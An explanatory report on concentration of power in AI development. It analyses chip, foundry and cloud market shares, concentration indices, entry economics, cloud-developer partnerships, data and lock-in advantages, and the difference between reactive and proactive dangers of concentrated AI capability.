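# Concentration of power in AI development and its reactive and proactive dangers

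## What concentrated AI capability means

Power in AI development is concentrated when a small number of companies, governments or individuals control most of what it takes to build and run advanced AI systems. Most of these systems are large models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters that a developer sets by training on vast amounts of data. Training at this scale costs so much that only a few organisations, the frontier developers, produce models at or near the highest level of capability. Some researchers and officials fear what these developers could do with their position, or what could happen to everyone who comes to rely on them. Others fear instead that dangerous capabilities will spread to so many people that nobody can keep track of them.

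"Power" and "concentration" each have several meanings, and much of the disagreement comes from people using the same word in different senses.

### From chips to decisions

An AI capability depends on a chain of inputs and choices. It starts with chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres and rent out the computing power, or compute, as a cloud service. The few companies that own cloud data centres on the largest scale are called hyperscalers. A developer uses compute and large amounts of data to train a model, then distributes it through a chatbot, a phone, an office program or a paid connection to other companies' software. Someone also decides what to train, whom to serve, what the system must refuse and when to switch it off.

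Each link can be concentrated to a different degree. The AI chip market is close to a monopoly. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, puts Nvidia's share at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. Everyday use is widely dispersed, because a huge number of people give AI systems their own instructions for their own purposes. A developer can loosen its hold on a model by publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it (an open-weight model). This doesn't make the supply of chips less concentrated, because whoever downloads a large model still needs hardware to run it on.

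When assessing how concentrated AI capability is, the stage of the supply chain with the fewest suppliers matters more than the average stage. For example, ten model developers are not independent sources of AI if they all depend on one chip supplier.

Concentration is also distinct from centralisation. Concentration is the degree to which few actors hold a resource or a power, while centralisation is the process by which control moves to fewer actors, at the limit to one. A market whose leader is slowly losing ground is concentrated but not centralising, while an evenly divided market undergoing a wave of mergers is centralising but not yet concentrated. The literature often conflates the two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, includes a risk labelled "power centralization", which it describes as AI-driven concentration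 of power and resources, leading to unequal benefits and a more unequal society. An expert who rates that risk as severe might be worried about the present level of concentration, the trend, or inequality, and we can't tell which from the rating.

### Power to do things and power over people

Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. They take this from the sociologist Max Weber, who treated resistance as central. Their definition also covers outcomes that nobody resists, such as a laboratory using AI to design a new drug. A government that uses AI to find and silence its critics also fits the definition, but its power is over people.

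The forum post *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* builds its argument on this difference. It summarises *Extreme power concentration*, a long assessment by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and ranks global problems. The post argues that automation could first concentrate what it calls "the power to get stuff done". Human labour would lose value, small groups would command large AI workforces, and one developer might pull far ahead of the others. Political power could then become concentrated too, if some people seize it, if some grow rich enough to sway governments, or if the public loses its ability to understand events and act together. 80,000 Hours places the problem among the most pressing in the world, but admits high uncertainty about its scope.

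A sceptic should question the inference from being able to do things to being able to rule people. A company could have an enormous capacity to produce goods and still be unable to make anyone do anything, so long as customers can leave, courts can fine it and officials can refuse its demands. The inference holds only if these checks stop working.

Michael Mann, another sociologist, distinguishes four sources of social power, which help identify which refusals are at stake. Ideological power works through what people believe and value, economic power through production and exchange, military power through organised force, and political power through the state's authority to make and enforce rules. Holders can convert one kind into another, but they lose some power in the process. A billionaire can pay for a political campaign but cannot order an arrest. An AI developer starts with economic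 power, and perhaps some ideological power if millions of people get their information from its chatbot. Chip sales figures don't show whether the developer, or a government that commandeers its systems, can also gain military and political power.

### The concentration index and its limits

Economists and competition authorities have a standard measure of economic concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. According to the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the index is small when a market has many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market.

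Take four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

If the two smallest merge, the market has three firms with 40, 30 and 30 per cent:

40² + 30² + 30² = 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400

The rise of 400 is twice the product of the merging shares (2 × 20 × 10), since (a + b)² exceeds a² + b² by 2ab. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. In this market, that number fell from 3.3 to 2.9.

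American competition authorities would object to that merger. Under the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission adopted in 2023, a market with an index above 1,800 (equivalent to about five and a half equal firms) is highly concentrated. The agencies presume a merger between competitors unlawful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market (JD Supra, *What You Need to Know*). The invented merger exceeds the index threshold but not the market-share threshold, because the new firm has exactly 30%. It would also have exceeded the looser thresholds in the 2010 guidelines, which were an index above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

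Covington's *Considering judicial treatment of the 2023 merger guidelines* (2025) reports that the Trump administration kept the guidelines, but says current officials probably won't rely on all of the theories in them. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still cites them in its third-quarter issue. The guidelines state how the agencies intend to judge mergers, but judges can disagree.

For AI chips, the index is between 6,889 and 7,178, nearly four times the threshold. Nvidia's 83% share contributes 6,889, and the remaining 17% adds at most 289, if a single rival holds all of it. The market is therefore very concentrated, if a court accepts "AI chips" as a market. This is not evidence of an offence, because the threshold applies to mergers, not to growth from selling better chips.

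The index has worse problems as a measure of power. It counts sales, so a model that a developer keeps for its own use has a market share of zero even if it is the most capable model in existence. It covers one market at a time, so a market split equally among ten developers gets a low score of 1,000 even if all ten rent their compute from the same company. It treats a firm as a single unit, so the score is the same whether a board can overrule the chief executive or nobody can. Stead and Hobbs point out that a lead in AI software might build up gradually, appear rapidly if AI systems begin to improve themselves, or change hands instantly if someone hacks the systems or takes them by force. Because the index relies on annual sales, it would register only the gradual change.

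Even if everyone had equal access to AI, some would be able to do more with it than others. Stead and Hobbs describe a government that combines AI with its existing security services to repress its citizens. Those citizens might have the same model on their phones, but they have no security services to combine it with.

The index can also overstate a firm's power. A firm with 60% of a market has little power over customers who can switch to a competitor in an afternoon.

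### Reactive and proactive dangers

The harms that might follow from concentrated AI capability may be intended or unintended. This distinction has no standard terms in the context of concentrated AI, so this report uses working definitions. A reactive danger is a harm that the holder of the capability doesn't intend, but that follows as people, firms and states respond to the concentration or depend on it. A proactive danger is a harm that follows when a holder deliberately uses the capability to gain, keep or extend power. For example, if hospitals across a country rely on one AI supplier and its systems fail, the resulting harm to patients is a reactive danger. If the supplier's owner secretly adjusts the same systems to favour a political candidate, the danger is proactive.

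Established risk categories overlap with reactive and proactive danger but don't match them exactly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, separates misuse from structural risks. In misuse, a user instructs an AI system to cause harm. Structural risks arise among many people, organisations or systems, and no change to a single person's behaviour or a single system's safety controls would have prevented the harm. Misuse is broader than proactive danger because it includes a lone criminal who uses a chatbot and has no particular power to protect. Structural risk is narrower than reactive danger in one respect. Better controls at the hospitals' supplier might well have prevented the failure, so the failure is not structural, but the damage is still widespread because everyone depends on one company. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks,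 Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts causes into intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal to the AI system. Reactive danger includes parts of the structural and accidental groups.

Reactive and proactive dangers are easy to tell apart in the cases of hospitals and election-rigging, but harder when a developer withholds a model for safety reasons.

Suppose testing shows that a new model could help an amateur break into the computers that run a power grid. The developer decides not to release it, and nobody else has a model as capable. The decision may well be right. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that when many groups hold a dangerous technology, the least cautious group can decide the outcome for everybody, which is a strong reason to keep the number of groups small. But the developer now has something close to exclusive access, meaning the use of an AI capability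 that others, including overseers, cannot use or inspect.

Under the working definitions, withholding the model is not yet a proactive danger, because the developer has not used it to gain, keep or extend power. Any harm from the withholding alone is reactive. For example, engineers elsewhere lack a tool that might have found security flaws in their own grid, and a rival government that hears about the model may rush to build its own. The danger becomes proactive if the developer uses the model against others, such as to read a regulator's correspondence or sabotage a competitor, even if the original decision to withhold it was honest. The classification depends on how the developer uses the model, which is fortunate because outsiders can sometimes verify a company's conduct but can seldom verify its reasons.

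Some cases are hard to classify under these definitions. A developer might use the withheld model to speed up its own research, as any firm would use its best tools, and widen its lead as a result. Whether this is a bid for power depends on what the developer intends to do with the lead, which it may not know yet.

Critics of withholding worry about this drift. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and calls the instinct to centralise access reasonable. He objects that a few private companies end up deciding, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier. Hendrycks and colleagues see a similar risk for governments, which might overcorrect for misuse by leaving AI to a trusted minority and create a regime that nobody can remove. The forum post *AI centralization and the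 One Ring* compares a single successful project to Tolkien's ring, which tempts and corrupts whoever holds it. The comparison illustrates how a holder with no ill intent could later become a proactive danger, but it isn't evidence of how often that would happen. The post is deliberately one-sided, though it concedes that decentralised development may make high safety standards harder to maintain.

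Access is exclusive, as defined, only if overseers are shut out too. A developer that keeps a model from the public but lets independent inspectors examine the model and how the developer's staff use it has restricted access without making it exclusive. This can preserve most of the safety benefit of restricting access while removing most of the secrecy.

### Why concentration alone is not catastrophe

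A concentrated industry can be expensive, unfair and fragile without being catastrophic. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims it could lead to either must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. They apply the same standard to the spread of AI, and consider neither concentration nor spread automatically safe.

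Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration with a compatible test that has three conditions, all of which must hold. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, the holder must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A dominant chip maker plausibly meets the first condition. But high prices do not disempower most of humanity, and customers can design their own chips, so someone would still have to show how the chip maker could meet the other two. A government that automates its police and army comes closer to meeting the test, because it no longer needs the cooperation of people who might refuse an order.

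The requirement that a holder *use* the power fits proactive dangers better than reactive ones. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a slower route that requires no intent: people hand consequential decisions to AI systems, gradually lose influence, and eventually have no realistic way to regain it. Delegation does not prove that this will happen, because people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to switch to, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts this outcome has to explain why these would disappear.

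Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, agrees that a threat model should explore particular mechanisms rigorously, and he explores how harms interact. In his model, AI brings a series of harms, including disinformation and a greater concentration of wealth and power, that together do more damage than each would in isolation. These interactions can also make concentrated power harder to correct. Voters and courts that could rein in an overly powerful company in ordinary times may fail to do so when nobody can agree on what the company has done. Any claim about whether correction will work therefore has to take account of the condition of the courts, the press and the electorate at the time, as well as the strength of the company.

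## How chips, compute and capital limit the number of developers

Training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips, data centres with enough electricity to run them, and enough money to pay for both before the model brings in any revenue. Many companies could write the software, but far fewer can get the chips and the money.

### From lithography machines to the cloud

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, whose short wavelength allows finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. A factory without them has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which is slower and ruins more chips.

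Most companies that design AI chips own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung took 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). TSMC's share was 64.4% in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026), so the market is becoming more concentrated. These figures include simple chips for televisions and power supplies, so TSMC's share of AI chips is probably higher.

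TSMC cannot quickly make more chips. The semiconductor analyst Lu Hsing-chih expects its factories to be running at full capacity by the end of 2026, after which it can raise output only by adding production lines. He estimates that it will spend $62 billion on factories and other long-lived assets in 2026 and about $93 billion in 2027, according to *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. While the factories are full, even a well-funded new developer may have to wait behind customers who booked earlier. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it.

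Nvidia dominates chip design, with an 83% share by value according to Stead and Hobbs. Some of its strongest challengers are also its customers. Google, for example, designs chips called tensor processing units, which it uses itself and now sells to other data centre operators. These sales contributed meaningfully to Google Cloud's growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). More competition between designers could lower Nvidia's prices, but it would do little to ease the shortage of factory capacity, because Nvidia and Google both depend on TSMC to make their chips.

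American export rules restrict the supply further. They forbid the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but don't stop those companies from using them remotely (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026).

Data centres are now so large that operators measure them by the electricity they use. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, the research organisation Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, roughly what 700,000 American homes use. Oracle, which is not among the three biggest cloud companies, plans to add 7,000 megawatts over the next few years and to exceed 10,000 in total by the end of its 2028 financial year, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

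A developer that can't build its own data centres can rent space in someone else's. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, puts Amazon's share of the cloud infrastructure market at 26% in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's at 19% and Google's at 16%. Oracle and Alibaba have 4% each. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports that Amazon's share fell by three percentage points in a year while Google's rose by three.

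These shares give very different values of the concentration index (HHI):

| Stage | Largest suppliers | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 |
| Foundries, all chips | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | 5,350 |
| AI chips | Nvidia 83% | 6,900–7,200 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 1,400 |

The cloud market is well below the 1,800 threshold for high concentration. AI accounts for only about a third of that market, and the rest includes ordinary web hosting and storage. The big three probably have a smaller share of the AI third than of the whole market. Specialised AI cloud companies, or neoclouds, had 5% of the whole market early in 2026 and a substantially larger share of its AI segments, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that's accelerating* (2026).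 But a developer who moves from Amazon to a neocloud still depends on Nvidia and TSMC.

### What it costs to compete

Developers seldom publish what a training run cost. The best-known figures come from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that the cost would reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), quotes him. His figures for 2025 and 2026 were forecasts, and a chief executive who needs to raise money has some reason to stress how much it takes, but he was better placed to know than almost anyone outside the industry. One cloud company told FTC staff that the computing power available for training was now the main limit on the quality of results.

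The largest companies' capital spending is easier to check because they report it to shareholders. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that at the end of October 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the year, up from about $640 billion in their January plans. Amazon alone planned $220 billion. In mid-November, AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) still put the total at about $730 billion.

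Even these companies are running short of spare cash. In the first nine months of 2026, the four brought in $498 billion from their operations and spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, according to a Turkish market report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!* (2026). A year earlier, they had $144.3 billion left after this spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares. LaC News24 reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they generate. They would have to borrow the difference or draw on their reserves.

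These capital spending totals are larger than the price of training one model because they pay for data centres that last for years, run many training jobs and serve millions of customers. Amazon's total also includes warehouses. A developer that rents its compute needs far less money at the outset, but it has to rent from companies that could use the same chips to train their own models. Even companies with enough money can't always get capacity on time. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

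### Why high fixed costs reduce the number of firms

A fixed cost is one that a company pays however much it sells. Training a model is mostly a fixed cost, since the bill is the same whether a thousand people use the result or a billion. The cost of answering one more question is a marginal cost. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that high fixed costs and very low marginal costs push the market for the most capable models towards concentration, because the developer with the most customers can spread its training bill over the most sales. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many different tasks.)

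A standard model from economics makes the argument precise. Suppose n identical firms sell the same product. When they sell a total quantity Q, the price is

P = a − bQ

where a is the most that any customer would pay and b is how fast the price falls as sales rise. Each unit costs c to supply, and each firm must also pay a fixed cost F. Every firm chooses its own quantity q, taking the quantities of the others as given.

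Selling one more unit earns a firm the margin P − c, but it also lowers the price by b on each of the q units the firm was already selling. The firm stops expanding when the gain equals the loss:

a − bQ − c = bq

Since the firms are identical, Q = nq, and solving for q gives

q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1))

The margin on each unit is bq, or (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the margin by the quantity gives each firm's profit before it pays F:

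profit before F = (a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

New firms keep entering as long as this profit covers F, so entry stops near

n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

rounded down to a whole number. Take a − c = 12 and b = 1:

| Number of firms | Margin per unit | Each firm's profit before F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 5.76 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.71 | 2.94 |

If the fixed cost F is 4, five firms break even and a sixth would push them all into loss. If F is 16, there is room for only two firms, and customers pay twice the margin. The number of firms falls without anyone buying a rival or breaking competition law.

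Growing demand increases the number of firms that can survive. If the number of customers quadruples, the firms can sell four times as much at any given price, so b falls from 1 to 1/4. With F = 16, the number of firms is then 12/√(0.25 × 16) − 1 = 5, the same as before the fixed cost went up. The number of firms therefore depends on whether the market grows as fast as the fixed cost. Suppose there are again five firms with F = 4, and the fixed cost rises tenfold, as it would from $1 billion to Amodei's upper figure of $10 billion. If the number of customers rises only fivefold, the formula gives 3.2, so three firms survive.

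Demand is growing quickly. The cloud infrastructure market has more than doubled in value in two years, according to TelecomTV, and AI is driving the increase. But cloud revenue isn't the same as revenue from models, and we can't infer from it how many developers the market will eventually support.

Vipra and Korinek go further and say that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Every market in the model above fits this definition, since a single firm would pay F only once, yet one of them supports five firms. A natural monopoly can therefore still have vigorous competition, and the frontier AI market then developed in roughly this way. *Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, counted at least 14 companies competing over frontier models in October 2024. In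 *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) describe fierce competition among the leading developers, though they still think economies of scale may concentrate the market later.

Fewer firms can also be better for the economy as a whole, even when customers lose. With F = 4, five firms leave customers with a surplus of 50 (the most they would have paid minus what they did pay), and the firms make nothing after fixed costs. With two firms, the customers' surplus falls to 32, but the firms make 24 between them, for a total of 56. The total is higher because two firms, rather than five, pay for the same expensive preparation. Vipra and Korinek therefore want authorities to keep the market open to challengers rather than simply maximize the number of developers. They also suggest that governments may need to regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with rules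 on quality, price and access.

### What the entry model leaves out

The model takes the fixed cost F as given, but developers choose how much to spend on training. If most customers choose the best AI model, each developer has a reason to outspend the others, and that reason is stronger in a bigger market. F then rises with demand, so there may never be room for more firms. The economist John Sutton studied this pattern in the early 1990s in industries that compete through advertising and research, and found that some of them stay concentrated however large they become. I doubt frontier AI is an exception, given how much developers compete on capability.

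Losses don't force firms out as quickly as the formula implies, either. Google can pay for its models out of advertising revenue, and investors may fund an unprofitable developer for years if they expect it to win later. So for a while there can be more developers than the market will support. Developers also don't sell identical products. A developer whose model is especially good at programming or especially cheap can keep its customers without having the best model overall. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition among models behind the frontier, where training costs less and open-weight models are available to everyone.

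The model's most serious omission is that the suppliers of compute decide who gets it and at what price. The model assumes instead that every firm can buy what it needs on the same terms. Several of these suppliers also own part of a developer or compete with one.

### Partnerships between cloud companies and developers

Between 2019 and 2024, the largest cloud companies invested in the two best-known independent AI developers. Microsoft reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. FTC staff examined these three partnerships, using the agency's power to demand internal documents.

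Much of the money that cloud companies invested in AI developers was due to come back to them as payment for cloud services, which FTC staff call circular spending. Anthropic, for example, committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud services and at least $3 billion on Google's. One cloud company noted that it was taking little risk because it could use the equipment itself or rent it out if its partner ran out of money.

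Developers that partnered with cloud companies got compute, engineering help and discounts, and some of the discounts were much larger than certain publicly advertised ones. In return, the cloud companies got a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, influence and information. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own paid service before releasing it on its partner's cloud. Some cloud companies gained access to their partner's models and training methods, and one cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue the work alone.

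The entry model helps show how such a deal affects other developers. Suppose that F = 16, so the market supports two firms, and that cloud partners then cut the fixed costs of three developers to 4 each. Each of the three earns 9 before fixed costs, so all three survive. A fourth developer without a partner would earn 5.76 before paying a fixed cost of 16. The partnerships raise the number of developers from two to three, but they also close the market to anyone who can't find a partner.

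There is some evidence of this squeeze. In the FTC's summary of the study, an employee of one cloud company complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were taking a disproportionate share of scarce chips, which encouraged hoarding. FTC staff also warned that a cloud company might limit the compute available to its partner's rivals, and that spending commitments and incompatible chips make it hard for a developer to leave. The staff did not show that any cloud company had cut off a rival.

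Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, objected to these warnings. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the contract terms but told readers to skip the section on possible effects or read it very sceptically, because a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. His caution about the effects is reasonable, since the staff said they had not analysed them. The evidence for the terms is stronger because it comes from the companies' own documents. Ferguson was also concerned about the partnerships. He thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and wanted the FTC to make sure that those companies didn't control AI developers in order to weaken that challenge.

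The documents run only to September 2024, and the developers have since become less dependent on a single partner. Microsoft and OpenAI have loosened the arrangement under which OpenAI used only Microsoft's cloud. Synergy now counts Anthropic as a cloud provider in its own right, with 2% of the market, according to ChannelNews. That market includes software services that a company can run on rented machines, so the figure doesn't mean that Anthropic owns 2% of the world's cloud data centres.

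### Owning more of the chain

A company is vertically integrated when it owns several stages of the same supply chain. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud service, trains models and uses them in its search engine. In *AI monopolies*, published in *Economic Policy*, Korinek and Vipra expect AI companies to face growing incentives to integrate with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products.

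Integration can lower prices. If one company has a monopoly on chips and another on models, and demand is the same as before (a − c = 12 and b = 1), the chip company adds a margin of 6, the developer adds 3, and customers pay 9 above cost. If the two merge, the combined company maximizes its profit with a single margin of 6. Customers pay less, and total profit rises from 27 to 36.

A company that buys a supplier or customer could use its control of one stage of production to shut out competitors at another. It might refuse to supply them, charge them more, or give them worse service. The concentration index doesn't measure this risk, because it doesn't change when the merging companies don't compete with each other.

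In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish and download open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. It promised to keep the site open (The Next Web, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*, 2026). Vipra and Korinek had warned three years earlier that large companies had an incentive to dominate the open-source ecosystem to cement their position. At that time, Hugging Face's investors included Nvidia and its chip competitors AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and Google. As sole owner, Nvidia could gradually make models easier to run on its own chips than on competitors' chips without breaking its promise to keep the site open, though it may never do so.

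SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, a popular AI programming tool, has already affected Cursor's access to models. Cursor had let programmers choose between models from competing developers. SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, and the two together have 3% of the cloud market in Synergy's figures. In August 2026, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. Programmers stand to lose a choice of models, although in this case a rival supplier is withdrawing rather than the merged company shutting rivals out. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) treats easy switching between AI tools as one of the conditions for the economic gains people expect from AI. A programmer who wants to keep using OpenAI's models can move to another tool, provided an independent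 one is still available.

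## How data, users and automated research can widen a lead

High fixed costs can limit an industry to a few developers without giving any of them a lasting lead. A lead tends to widen when the leader's current model helps it build or sell the next one, for example through data from users, the effort users have put into setting up its products, or research that its AI systems carry out.

### Data from users

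People who use a chatbot show its developer where it fails when they rephrase a question, reject a suggested line of code or give up halfway through a task. The developer can train its next model on records of these interactions. If that model is better and attracts more users, the developer gets more records to train on.

Each extra batch of data helps less than the one before, though. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind laboratory measured how a language model's prediction error falls as it trains on more text. One part of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/D^0.28, where D is the amount of text, so ten times as much text cuts that part to about 52% of what it was. If a leader has ten times as much data as its rival and both increase their data tenfold, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage, but the gap between their errors shrinks by about half.

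Hoffmann and colleagues studied general text. Text from paying customers may teach a developer more, word for word, than text from the web, but customers also repeat themselves, and a developer learns little from the millionth request for a polite e-mail. A large user base probably helps most with unusual requests. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) note in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI systems handle common situations well but can fail in rare ones, for which they have little or no data.

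A developer with few users can generate some of its training data. In mathematics and programming, a model can write thousands of solutions, a program can check them, and the developer keeps the correct ones. This works less well for legal advice or fiction, where no program can check whether an answer is good. Shumailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lost rare cases in the original data. Other researchers found the same year that developers could avoid this loss by keeping the original human data in the training set.

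Followers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In 2023, a Stanford team spent less than $600 teaching a small model called Alpaca to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Later that year, Berkeley researchers found that such imitations picked up the stronger model's style much better than its knowledge. Distillation can narrow a lead cheaply, but it only works on models the follower can query.

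Evidence is mixed on whether a lack of high-quality data could hold back AI progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite work suggesting that it could, and other work suggesting that most new algorithms get more out of the data developers already have. They add that a successful developer can spend its revenue on more data. A rich newcomer could match that advantage without having any users, because it comes from having money.

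### Agents that are hard to leave

Most people can switch chatbots in a few minutes. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, argued in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (November 2026) that personal agents will be much harder to switch. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Google and Microsoft all offer such agents, which buy products, send e-mails and make reservations for their users. An agent gradually learns what its user likes and gains access to the user's bank, calendar and e-mail accounts. Von Thun thinks developers want this lock-in because their models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks.

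Suppose a rival's agent would be worth $5 a month more to a user than her current one. To switch, she would have to reconnect her accounts, grant new permissions and correct the new agent's mistakes about her preferences, and she would pay $120 to avoid that work. The better agent would take two years to make up for it, so if she expects her current agent to catch up within a year, she should stay. Her current agent could be worth up to $10 a month less than the rival's for a year, and its developer would still keep her.

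The loop breaks if users can take their history with them. Much of an agent's information about a user comes from e-mails and bank records that a new agent could read too, unless the company that controls the mailbox or phone blocks it. Users could also ask the old agent to write down everything it has learned about them. Von Thun wants governments to require competing services to work together (interoperability) so that people can switch easily.

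He concedes that the market for agents is still competitive. This is weak evidence against his prediction, because companies that expect to keep customers for years have a strong reason to compete for them at the start. A better objection is that nobody has yet shown how hard it is to switch agents.

Lock-in protects a developer's market share without improving its models. But agents could strengthen the data loop, because they record whole tasks and whether each one succeeded. For example, a record of a failed booking is more useful to a developer than a conversation that stops without a clear outcome.

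### Knowledge that used to be dispersed

An agent provider could learn things about millions of people that no company could previously have gathered in one place. This bears on an old argument against central planning. In the 1930s, the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a well-informed planning board could run an economy efficiently. Friedrich Hayek replied in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no board could be well enough informed, because much of the relevant knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty. The people who have this knowledge often can't put it into words or send it to a planner in time, so Hayek concluded that they should make the decisions themselves.

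Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this conclusion in two ways. It turns local know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, for example by learning from recordings of expert workers. It also lets a headquarters process far more information than any group of managers could.

They model a headquarters and N local managers, who might each run a café. Joint direction by headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort by λ. A manager working alone can realise a share α of the value that her effort would have in partnership with headquarters. Headquarters can process information about only K cafés at a time. If the managers are alike and their knowledge can travel, central ownership produces more value whenever

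λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Take ten cafés with α = 0.2. If headquarters can handle only two of them, the condition requires λ to exceed 6.2, so coordination would have to make effort more than six times as valuable. If it can handle five, the threshold falls to 2.5. If AI lets it handle all ten, a coordination gain of 25% is enough. (Central ownership can sometimes win below these thresholds too.)

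If the knowledge can't be transferred, local ownership works better. A manager who owns her café keeps some of the benefit of learning her customers' tastes even if she falls out with headquarters, so she puts more effort into learning them.

Retailers centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the headquarters of the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This fits their theory, but cheap imports and bulk buying also favoured large chains, so information technology can't explain the whole increase.

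They also describe forces that keep decisions local. People still read faces and handle rare situations better than machines. Signals take time to travel, which matters when a decision must be made within milliseconds. Laws may require a human pilot or judge, and many people would want one anyway. Knowledge can also flow outwards, for example if a small café rents an AI model with all the knowledge held at a large chain's headquarters.

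The argument is mostly about companies that use AI, rather than those that develop it. A supermarket chain, for example, could centralise its decisions using a model from any of several competing developers. The argument is relevant to a developer's lead mainly because larger, more centralised customers would want AI that can run a whole business, and whoever supplies it would gain access to a lot of knowledge.

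### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers use AI to write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train models. If the resulting model is better at this work, it can help more in building its successor. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better algorithms let a developer reach a given level of capability with less training compute, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Algorithms have already improved a lot. By their figures, the training needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 model fell by a factor of 700 between its release in 2019 and 2026.

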